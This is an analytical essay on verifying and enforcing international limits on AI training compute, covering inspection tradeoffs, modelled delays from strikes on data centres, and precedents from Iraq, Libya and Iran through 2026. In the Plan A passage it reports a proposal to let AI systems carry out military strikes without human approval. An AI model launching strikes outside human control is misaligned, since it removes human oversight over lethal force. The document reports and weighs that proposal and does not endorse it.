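According to Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because a state needs to see enough of its rival's program to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a later war. The problem is worst when satellites can't confirm compliance and when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are relatively easy to verify because they are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. A fermenter is much harder, since it might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who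 checks it may learn valuable commercial secrets.

A large AI data centre is visible by satellite, but the same chips may serve customers, analyse intelligence and train a forbidden model. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal which sites do military work, where the bottlenecks are and how quickly the country could expand its computing. Combined with details of the power supply, this information would be very useful to an attacker choosing targets.

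Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite this danger. But each had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. A target that can't retaliate takes a much greater risk when it hands over a list of its data centres, and would have good reason to leave some off. The omission would then look like evidence of a secret program.

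Daley argues that better technology can make agreement harder, even though a good sensor can replace a foreign inspector. The same analysis that detects a forbidden run can also extract other information from harmless data. For example, a series of weekly reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and a record of failures might show how reliable the country's computers are. The other side can also store the data and study them later with better AI. A government that foresees this will offer less data, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access.

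Better analysis could make a deal impossible. Suppose a coercer needs at least six inspections a year and the target will tolerate up to eight, so they could agree on six, seven or eight. Better analysis then lets the coercer manage with four, but each visit now reveals so much more that the target will tolerate only three, so they can no longer agree on a number.

Daley hasn't shown that this usually happens. In the example, the two sides could still have agreed if the target had remained willing to accept five visits, so the outcome depends on whether the coercer's needs fall faster than the target's tolerance. He is also considering a bargain in which the United States and China warn each other of large training runs, and both want it to work. A target under attack has more to fear from each disclosure, so its tolerance would probably fall faster.

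His main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. A device might report only that no run at a site had exceeded 10^26 operations that week. Before accepting the device, the two sides would test how much more someone could learn by querying it repeatedly or combining its answers with other sources.

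Parts of such a system exist. Some recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which can run a test on a secret model and reveal only the result. The UN board doubts that it would be secure against every method available to a government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the idea would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. No filter can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

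Limiting what verification reveals would also protect a state's secrets better than its buildings. A device that reports only "yes" or "no" still has to be inside the data centre, and the coercer has to know that the data centre exists. Inspectors from a neutral country could withhold the addresses and report only their verdict, but satellites would already have revealed the largest sites. The secrecy would mainly protect smaller sites, which would also worry the coercer most.

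### How governments have settled on an acceptable amount of doubt

No system of checks will make a coercing state certain that hidden training runs have stopped. The state has to decide how much doubt it can accept, as earlier governments did with nuclear tests.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake detectors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate and how much spying the inspections would allow. Daley stresses that no scientist had calculated either one.

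The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it needed no inspections. Negotiators could likewise set a compute limit high enough for outsiders to detect most violations, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. This is a practical argument for a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP over one of 10^24.

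Uncertainty also helped opponents of a full test ban argue that it was impossible to verify. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody could be sure how practical this was, because that depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be. Daley expects the same dispute over compute, where a politician who opposes a deal can always describe one more way to hide a cluster. In a coercing state, opposing a deal would mean arguing for more bombing.

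The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a closer parallel to a compute limit because it set a numerical cap, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for such caps. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. In the 1980s American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. The two standard ways of estimating training compute can differ by about the same factor.

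The two governments dealt with the doubt in stages. They agreed from the start that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for an explanation. The Reagan administration still accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while some seismologists thought the estimates were too high because shock waves travel differently under the Soviet test site than under the one in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new rules that allowed such measurements for the larger tests.

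Two states could test how accurately they can estimate the size of each other's training runs. Each could carry out a run of known size, well below the limit, while the other estimated its size from power readings and chip counts. They would then know how far off their estimates were likely to be, and could use that evidence to set a margin for error.

They would also have to agree in advance on what to do about doubtful evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: asking for an explanation, investigating one site, pausing a cluster and imposing partial penalties. A coercer that kept to these steps would strike only after a clear breach. The earlier steps take time, though, so the agreement would have to let inspectors pause a suspicious run while they investigated.

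This kind of shared knowledge has been slow to build. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, and suggests that governments or independent scientists begin before any treaty talks. Two states already exchanging threats would find it harder to begin joint tests, because each would have to show the other a working data centre.

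## What strikes on data centres could enforce

If inspectors report a forbidden training run and the target refuses to stop it, the coercer's most direct option is to destroy the chips. The coercer would have to destroy nearly all of the target's chips to hold it below a compute limit this way.

About 8,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million frontier AI chips to China. If all those chips were as fast as H100s, an attacker that destroyed 90% of them would leave 110,000, enough to complete the run in under a month. The attacker would have to destroy more than 99% to prevent even a year-long run. About 80 surviving chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year. The surviving chips would probably be scattered across small sites that are hard to find, but the target would have to move or link them before training,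 and someone might notice.

Strikes alone are therefore unlikely to hold an unwilling state below 10^26 FLOP for good. They could still delay its program.

### How long strikes would delay a program

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on AI hardware would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. It uses milestones from the AI Futures Project for the effective compute that a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence might require, and compares how soon each country would reach that level with and without an attack. The model bases growth in computing capacity on a forecast of chip supply, and the distribution of that capacity on Epoch AI's data on large clusters. It also includes a software progress component from the AI Futures Project, in which more compute for research leads to better algorithms.

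The model's scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks chip production, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the target pools its surviving chips.

| Level of attack | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or chip production | Data centres alone: little delay, even if 90% of compute is lost. Chip production alone: a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but mainly if the attack comes early. |
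| Medium | Both together | Not much more delay at the peak, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

The delays range from roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

Destroying data centres alone achieves little because so many new chips are on the way. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and its orders for new chips would triple the total every year. If an attack destroys 90 units, the 200 due over the next year still arrive, so the country ends that year with 210 instead of 300. A year later it has 810 instead of 900.

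Attacking chip production stops deliveries of new chips, but it works best before most of the chips the target will need have been made. By the time a rival's models are good enough to alarm a foreign government, many of those chips are already installed. An attacker can therefore cause the longest delay when it has the least evidence of danger. A declared compute limit partly solves this problem, because the attacker can point to a forbidden training run without waiting for proof that the resulting model is dangerous.

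Rough calculations give similar delays. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× to 10× a year, better methods would make up for a permanent loss of 90% of a country's compute in about one to two years, provided the loss didn't also slow research.

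The target can recover faster by pooling its chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of all surviving and new compute to the leading company, which uses all of it for AI research and development. Suppose that before the attack the company owned 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and used 37% of them to serve customers, the model's starting assumption, leaving 12.6 units for research. If the attack destroys half the country's compute, pooling gives the company 45 units for research, more than three times as many as before. In this example, the attacker would have to destroy over 86% of the country's compute to leave the company with less research compute than it had before the attack.

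In the model, pooling compute nearly offsets the effect of a medium attack. After some minimal attacks, the leading developer ends up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

### What the estimates assume

The model assumes that the target will spend whatever it takes to keep building data centres on the original schedule. Its author acknowledges that strikes would frighten investors and insurers. If the government didn't replace their money, the delay would be longer. The model is therefore a good test of whether force could stop an unwilling state, but a poor forecast of how strikes would affect a government that has doubts about the AI race.

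The three-year ceiling also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If automated researchers improve algorithms very quickly, the target soon needs far fewer chips, but losing chips matters for longer if research stays closer to its present pace. The model also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important ones help mainly in large runs, so a target left with few chips would gain less from them, which would lengthen the delay.

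Other assumptions in the model favour the attacker. One is that most new compute will keep going into a small number of very large sites. If developers spread it out, an attacker would have to hit more places. The share of compute destroyed is also an input, so the model leaves out failed attacks and retaliation.

Even so, the author expects a serious attack to involve several dozen targets and thinks this would be enormously difficult against a nuclear power. It would be hard for the United States and nearly impossible for China, which would have to destroy many more sites with a military less able to operate far from home. In the model, China has only 9% of the world's AI compute at the time of the strikes. It also relies heavily on imported chips, so attacking the supply chain would hurt its own program. China is therefore less able than the United States to enforce a limit by force, even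 though it has more reason to fear being overtaken.

The one-to-five-year range is only a rough guide, because many of these assumptions could be wrong. The conclusion that strikes delay a program without ending it is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the details of the model. *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument, that enough progress in algorithms and chips will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without big data centres.

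### What a declared limit adds

A lasting halt therefore needs the target government's consent. A government that decides to comply can order its companies to stop training, including at sites the coercer never found. With a declared limit, the government knows what to order. The coercer then only has to convince the government that stopping is better than carrying on, and does not have to destroy nearly every chip.

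Enforcing a compute limit may be hard if strikes only cause delay. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state that halts AI development is about as badly off as one that is attacked, since it loses the program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their defence of MAIM. The objection is strong against a demand to give up AI altogether, but a state that accepted a training limit of 10^26 FLOP would lose less, because it would keep its existing models and the data centres that strikes would destroy.

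Whether the target accepts a limit also depends on how long the limit lasts. Suppose strikes would set the target back three years, after which it expects to build a superintelligence. If it accepts a permanent limit, it may give up superintelligence for good to avoid a three-year delay. Judged by AI progress alone, it should refuse. A limit that expires after two years would delay it less than the strikes would. So a coercer that can threaten only delay is more likely to get the target to agree to a temporary limit than to a permanent one.

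The target would also consider that strikes would disrupt businesses and public services that use the same data centres, and could lead to a wider war.

Abecassis thinks the coercer is more likely to turn to heavier threats. In his essay for MIRI, he distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens damage that would leave the state worse off even if the project succeeded. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but it works only if it makes failure nearly certain. If sabotage only delays a project that might bring world dominance, a highly motivated state will accept the delay. The coercer then has to threaten targets outside the AI program, or general hostilities.

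Attacking ports or power stations over training runs would undermine a limited war aim even if the demand stayed the same, because the government under attack would have good reason to suspect that the attacker wants more than a compute limit.

### Whether a target would believe the threat

Striking data centres has become a subject of American policy debate. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a short AI-generated summary, says that the Center for a New American Security published a report suggesting such strikes. The South China Morning Post, quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, describes a more limited proposal, reporting that Jacob Stokes of the think tank told an online event that US agencies should begin assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including espionage and strikes. No government has turned this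 advice to prepare into a threat.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such threats would be credible, because the target could deter the attack. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States could strengthen their fear of nuclear war by promising massive retaliation in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same difficulty. States that feared a rival's rise have sometimes started preventive wars, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

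The other doubt is whether the attacks would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if someone tampers with it. He also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The attack succeeded but probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, in which players act out an AI race, the two sides sabotaged each other and progress slowed, but even missile strikes never stopped it. He admits the sample is small. The results of such games also depend on their designers' beliefs about sabotage.

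Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are very exposed now. Most companies guard their secrets poorly, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses, or moving data centres underground, would take time and money that a state in a race would rather spend on AI. This is a good argument that attacks would harm AI projects. The strike model's results largely support it, but in the model a determined state recovers.

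They also answer the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project it feared without waiting to be attacked. They add that the victim wouldn't need to know who was responsible, since the general risk of sabotage could discourage a project.

Neither reply helps much with a compute limit as a war aim. Wildeford and Delaney mainly worry that the target would retaliate, which is a danger whatever the attacker's reason for striking. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a race to superintelligence would bring a risk of war with or without MAIM, which may be true but doesn't make a particular threat more believable. A coercer that offers to stop also can't stay anonymous, because the target has to know whose promise it is accepting. A state that declares a compute limit therefore loses much of the protection that makes covert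 sabotage attractive.

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It might delay dangerous projects for some years while states build a more stable arrangement. A rival that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting its program, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The model suggests that large attacks could provide the delay Hendrycks and Khoja want. The two sides still disagree over whether the threat of such a delay would lead a rival to negotiate or only to race harder.

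Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, with China as the attacker. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25%

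These are one person's judgements about a slowdown of six months or more, so his estimate for a lasting halt would presumably be lower. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to settle if China also restrained its own program. An attacker that raced ahead while bombing its rival would probably provoke escalation instead.

A state may also decline to strike when it easily could. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the other broke their agreement. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running.

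Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that the injured side would destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could strike and expect to lose its own data centres in return, or it could join the race and keep them. Striking might not remove the American lead, because the Americans could have copied their new models elsewhere. By the 2030s, China would also have to destroy chip plants and much of an automated economy to prevent a quick recovery. Forethought has so little trust in governments to follow through that it proposes letting AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval.

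Plan A is an extreme case because it assumes far more compute than exists now and two countries that agreed to be vulnerable. A coercer today would have less compute to destroy, but its target would try to stop it.

### Small strikes and repeated strikes

An attack large enough to delay a program for several years would be hard to present as limited. In the strike model, such a delay requires dozens of targets. New chips quickly replace the few that a small strike destroys, and pooling can more than make up the rest. The model's author sees a small strike that caused a delay of several years as the most plausible way for kinetic attacks to become politically acceptable. The attacker could present such a strike as limited and offer negotiations at the same time, and the target would find it harder to justify full-scale retaliation.

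A small strike could still work as the kind of warning that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, especially if a declared limit made clear which run the target had to end. Delaney thinks that escalating gradually could make later threats more believable while leaving time to negotiate. But the warning's effect would depend on the larger attack that might follow, and the target could disperse its chips, strengthen its defences and pool its compute before the coercer struck again.

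Repeated strikes work best in the model because the attacker keeps destroying 90% of new compute every month, but such a campaign has no natural end. To the target, it would look like an attempt to control its technology permanently, whatever limit the attacker had announced. If the attacker also bombed new data centres used only to answer users' questions, the target could not avoid the strikes by keeping to the limit.

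The strikes could also create the kind of program the attacker feared. The model's author expects a government under attack to move its leading projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence control and to prioritize capabilities that could defeat the attacker.

A coercer could make its aim more believable by striking only after a specific breach, sparing sites that keep to the limit and stopping as soon as the forbidden run ends. But the target could then rebuild during every pause. In the earlier illustration, a year without strikes would let its capacity grow from 10 units to 210. All 210 units would be legal under a limit on the size of single runs, so the coercer would have to leave them alone to keep its promise, even though they would make the next forbidden run easier.

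## Limits imposed by force on Iraq, Libya and Iran

Iraq, Libya and Iran each accepted limits on their weapons programs under sanctions and the threat of force. Some of the limits were numerical, as a compute limit would be, and inspectors checked compliance. The United States and its allies later attacked all three countries, though not always for reasons related to the limits. Iran had stopped complying before it was attacked.

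| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Libya, from 2003 | Iran, from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | No nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and no long-range missiles | Much the same | A small, peaceful enrichment program |
| Number | Missile range of 150 km | Missile range of 300 km and payload of 500 kg | 3.67% enrichment and a 300 kg stockpile |
| Checking | UN and IAEA inspectors | American and British visits, then the IAEA | IAEA inspectors |
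| What the target did | Destroyed its weapons but hid the evidence until 1995 | Gave up its program | Complied until a year after the US withdrew |
| Did coercion end? | No | Yes, until an attack in 2011 over another matter | Partly, until sanctions returned in 2018 |

### Iraq, 1981 to 1998

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor complex in Iraq. Pauly writes that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, responded by giving the nuclear program more resources and hiding it better. His scientists avoided foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies and looked for other ways to enrich uranium. Israel first heard of the secret enrichment work in 1989. By then Iraq was making real progress, and two historians of the program think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

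The war over Kuwait wrecked the program, and in April 1991 the UN Security Council's Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq could keep no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, no missiles with a range above 150 km, and no factories for making any of them. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, would check the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA checked the nuclear program. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed, and a breach would end the ceasefire. Before the war Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals, so it badly needed relief from the sanctions.

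The members of the Security Council disagreed about what would count as reaching this end state, though it was clear on paper. France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions in steps as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

Saddam at first told his scientists to resume work on centrifuges. The threat of renewed force changed his mind, and he ordered the weapons destroyed. He also had the records destroyed, because his advisers feared that admitting to the old programs would give the United States a reason to attack. Iraq then could not convincingly prove that the weapons were gone. A state that deleted a forbidden AI model would also have difficulty proving it had done so.

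Pauly's best evidence comes from recordings of Saddam's meetings. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and received nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". In 1993, after resisting for two years, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope that sanctions would end, but they continued. The next year Saddam sent troops towards Kuwait, planning to withdraw them in exchange for sanctions relief. He backed down without getting any.

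In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who had helped to run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors. Iraq assumed that he would reveal everything, so it packed its hidden documents into boxes, left them on a chicken farm Kamil owned and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The papers described biological weapons that the inspectors had not suspected, and Western governments decided that Iraq was very good at lying. The CIA concluded in 2004, however, that Iraq had made a real attempt to disclose what it had hidden.

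American policy also hardened. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors that August. They left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

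The recordings are unusually good evidence of what a target expected, since Saddam was not speaking to foreigners. They don't show that full honesty in 1991 would have brought relief. Iraq had deceived inspectors for four years, so it was partly responsible for their suspicion. Pauly also accepts that after 1998 the size of the demand may explain Iraq's defiance better than doubts about the promise, because no concession on weapons could satisfy a government that wanted Saddam gone.

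### The Al Samoud 2 missile

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, under threat of invasion. Pauly concedes that his theory doesn't explain this, since Iraq had little reason to expect that cooperation would save it. The inspectors found no active nuclear, chemical or biological program, but they did find that two types of missile, the Al Fatah and the Al Samoud 2, could fly about 30 km beyond the permitted range.

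Iraq argued that its operational missiles would stay within the limit because they were heavier than the ones it had tested. The inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2s anyway, and it was still destroying them when the United States invaded in March 2003.

Iraq exceeded the 150 km limit by 20%. Under a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP, an equivalent breach would be a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and two estimates of the same training run, both made in good faith, can differ by more than 20%. Negotiators could also argue over which operations count, much like the argument about test conditions. Even so, the 150 km limit worked, because inspectors could identify a breach and Iraq began to correct it within weeks.

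It made no difference, because the United States by then wanted more than the resolution demanded. A year earlier, President George W. Bush had told a group of senators about Saddam, "we're taking him out". An Iraqi official told the chief inspectors before the war, "Whatever we do, it is a done deal." Bush's final ultimatum gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

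Early in 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that it could not keep so many troops ready for battle through the hot summer, so the inspectors in Iraq had little time left, whatever they found. A state threatening data centres with missiles or malware would not need to keep an army ready, so it could give inspectors longer.

### Libya's bargain and the attack of 2011

The threat alone did not produce a deal with Libya. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush sent word to Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, that the United States would destroy his weapons of mass destruction unless he gave them up. Pauly finds that Qaddafi took the threat seriously. Yet around the same time, Libya paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology on the black market, at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

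Secret talks on weapons began in March 2003. Qaddafi feared that the United States and Britain wanted a confession to use as grounds for war, as he thought they had done with Iraq. They reassured him in three main ways:

- They had already begun to treat weapons separately from an older dispute over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya could settle that one first.
- They kept the talks secret from Israel and from American officials who opposed a deal, such as John Bolton, then a senior diplomat.
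- They showed Libya what they already knew. In October 2003 they seized five containers of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, the *BBC China*, and told Libya in private instead of announcing it.

Qaddafi's son later said that the two governments had convinced his father they were sincere by handling the seizure quietly. Libya let American and British experts visit within two weeks, but it did not admit to its nuclear weapons work until their second visit, in December.

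Then American soldiers captured Saddam. Pauly's chronology suggests that the capture nearly wrecked the deal, although one popular account says it frightened Qaddafi into giving up his weapons. Libya had already made its main admissions, and it now asked for a delay and a new promise that the United States would not seek to overthrow its government. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spent half an hour on the phone reassuring Qaddafi, and Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

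Libya agreed to end its nuclear program, destroy its chemical weapons and scrap missiles that could carry more than 500 kg over 300 km. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan's network had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In a joint letter that year, Britain and Libya promised not to use force against each other.

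In 2011 the United States, Britain and other NATO countries bombed Qaddafi's forces during a civil war, saying he was about to massacre civilians. Nobody accused him of restarting the nuclear program. Rebels killed him later that year. According to several memoirs and later interviews, President Obama's senior advisers hardly discussed the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene. A few junior staff worried that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack.

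The coercion over weapons ended when Libya complied, and the peace lasted more than seven years. But Libya had no protection in disputes over other issues, and it isn't clear that keeping the program would have provided any. Libyan leaders thought in 2003 that they were a few years from a bomb, but one historian Pauly cites calls the project more of a plan than a program. A state that gave up large training runs could likewise find that the promise it received covered only training runs.

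### The 2015 limits on Iran

Iran's July 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers came closest to the kind of bargain a compute limit would involve. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for power reactors but far below weapons grade, and could stockpile no more than 300 kg of it. Both limits were to last 15 years, and others covered the number and type of centrifuges. Iran would get relief from sanctions in exchange for accepting these limits and close inspection by the IAEA.

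American negotiators had to convince Iran that it would get the promised relief. They separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights, so that Iran could get the nuclear sanctions lifted without settling the other disputes. They also discouraged Israel from bombing during the talks and agreed on limits to Congress's role in reviewing the deal.

Iran complied with the 2015 nuclear deal, and the Trump administration certified this in 2017. President Trump still withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. His administration listed twelve demands, most of which went far beyond the nuclear program.

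Pauly uses Iran's oil exports to test whether more economic pain would produce more concessions. When Iran negotiated between 2013 and 2015, sanctions had cut its exports to just over a million barrels a day. By 2020, new sanctions had pushed them below half a million. Iran made no concessions and instead gradually broke the limits, enriching uranium to about 4.5%, then 20% and finally 60%. Other things had also changed, including the number of demands and the American killing of an Iranian general in 2020, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sanctions. But Iran's response is hard to explain if severe punishment is what makes a target comply.

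When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021, the two sides settled most of the technical questions. Iran also wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make."

In both Libya and Iran, the government that made the promise kept it, and a later one broke or forgot it. This counts in favour of a compute limit that expires after two years, because one government could remain in office throughout.

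### Better centrifuges under the same numbers

By June 2025 Iran's best centrifuges were about six times as efficient as those of 2015, according to *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by QOSHE. Iran had also learned to install them faster.

A limit on the number of centrifuges restricts enrichment much less when each machine does six times as much work. If a hall of centrifuges from 2015 would need 12 months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, the same number of new machines could do it in two months without exceeding the limit.

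The limits on the uranium itself held up better, because 300 kg of uranium at 3.67% contains the same amount of uranium-235 whichever machine enriched it. Better centrifuges only shorten the time needed to enrich that stock to a more dangerous level. A limit in FLOP is more like the limit on machines, since it restricts an input that can become more productive.

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement foresaw that Iran could not unlearn what it discovered, so they restricted some of its research and which centrifuges it could build. Iran stopped observing those restrictions only after the United States left the agreement. The article argues that bombing cannot remove the knowledge Iran has gained since then. Iran could still dilute its uranium or ship it abroad, but its engineers would keep that knowledge.

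Centrifuges improved sixfold in ten years, or about 1.2× a year, which is slow by the standards of AI. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the same gain takes about 20 months, and at 10× a year it takes about nine months.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. By then Iran had far exceeded the 2015 limits, and hours before the first Israeli strikes the IAEA had formally found it in breach of its obligations to inspectors.

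In a speech after the American attack, Trump said the objective had been to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. He claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" its main enrichment sites and warned of much larger attacks if Iran did not make peace. Destroying the sites was a limited aim pursued by brute force, and it required nothing of Iran. Trump also demanded that Iran make peace, but he did not specify which act would be enough.

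The attack badly damaged the program and drove out most of the inspectors. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. The attackers set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but afterward knew much less about the uranium it already had.

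### The aims of the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations with Iran. American officials described their aims in several ways over the following weeks.

- **28 February.** Trump said the strikes would destroy Iran's missiles and navy, as reported by Ward (2026), in *What Is ‘Operation Epic Fury’*. In the same speech, according to the summary with the transcript from Singju Post (2026), he spoke of preventing a nuclear-armed Iran and offered immunity to security forces that laid down their arms. AP's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026) led with his appeal to the Iranian public.
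- **2 March.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summed up the mission as "destroy the missile threat, destroy the navy, no nukes", as quoted in QOSHE's *The Abiding Question of the Iranian Bomb* (2026), another reposted Foreign Affairs article.
- **1 April.** Trump said the operation would deny Iran the ability to build a nuclear bomb.
- **After the April ceasefire.** Hegseth declared every objective achieved but left the nuclear program out of his detailed list, according to Ruhe (2026), in *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran*, published by JINSA, a think tank that favours a harder line on Iran.

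The administration denied that its aims had changed. The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) collects statements by officials who repeat the aims of destroying Iran's missiles and navy. One official adds the aim of preventing Iran from rebuilding quickly. But QOSHE's *Trump’s Least Bad Option in Iran* (2026), also from Foreign Affairs, says the objectives changed almost daily.

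The official lists included the missiles and the navy from the first day, which supports the administration's claim about those. The nuclear aim is less clear, because Trump gave it as a reason for the war, but the US military's list of target types included no nuclear sites, and Ruhe writes that the campaign hit only nuclear sites already struck in 2025. The position on regime change was also unclear, since the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a war whose official objectives were mostly about weapons.

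The bigger problem with these lists as war aims is that almost every item describes something the attacker would do. Iran had no reason to expect the bombing to stop if it sank its own navy, because nobody had offered that. A compute limit would at least specify something for the target to do. But Iran was negotiating over its nuclear program when the attack began, and a government attacked during negotiations has little reason to think that agreeing to a compute limit would protect it.

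### The ceasefire and the missing uranium

After 38 days of bombing, the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, but some fighting continued. In June, Trump said that a ceasefire in the region means "shooting in a more moderate manner" (Madhani and Lee, 2026, *With Trump in a holding pattern on Iran war*).

In mid-June, the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The exchange was uneven because a president can withdraw a waiver far more quickly than Iran could enrich its uranium again.

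The United States and Iran disagreed about the terms almost at once. AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reported that American officials announced on 22 June that Iran would invite inspectors back. The same day, Iran's spokesman denied that Iran had made any new commitment, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV.

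Iran and the United States could not agree on the deal's dates. Ruhe writes that Trump had declared the ceasefire over by late July, though his officials said they were still negotiating. In August, Pakistani sources said the two sides had extended the 60-day period. A senior Iranian source said the deal had never had a start date, so there was nothing to extend (Hafezi 2026, *Iran, US not discussing ceasefire extension, senior Iranian official says*). The deadline passed on 17 August without a final agreement. A compute limit would need a start date to avoid the same dispute, and because a training run might already be under way when the terms took effect.

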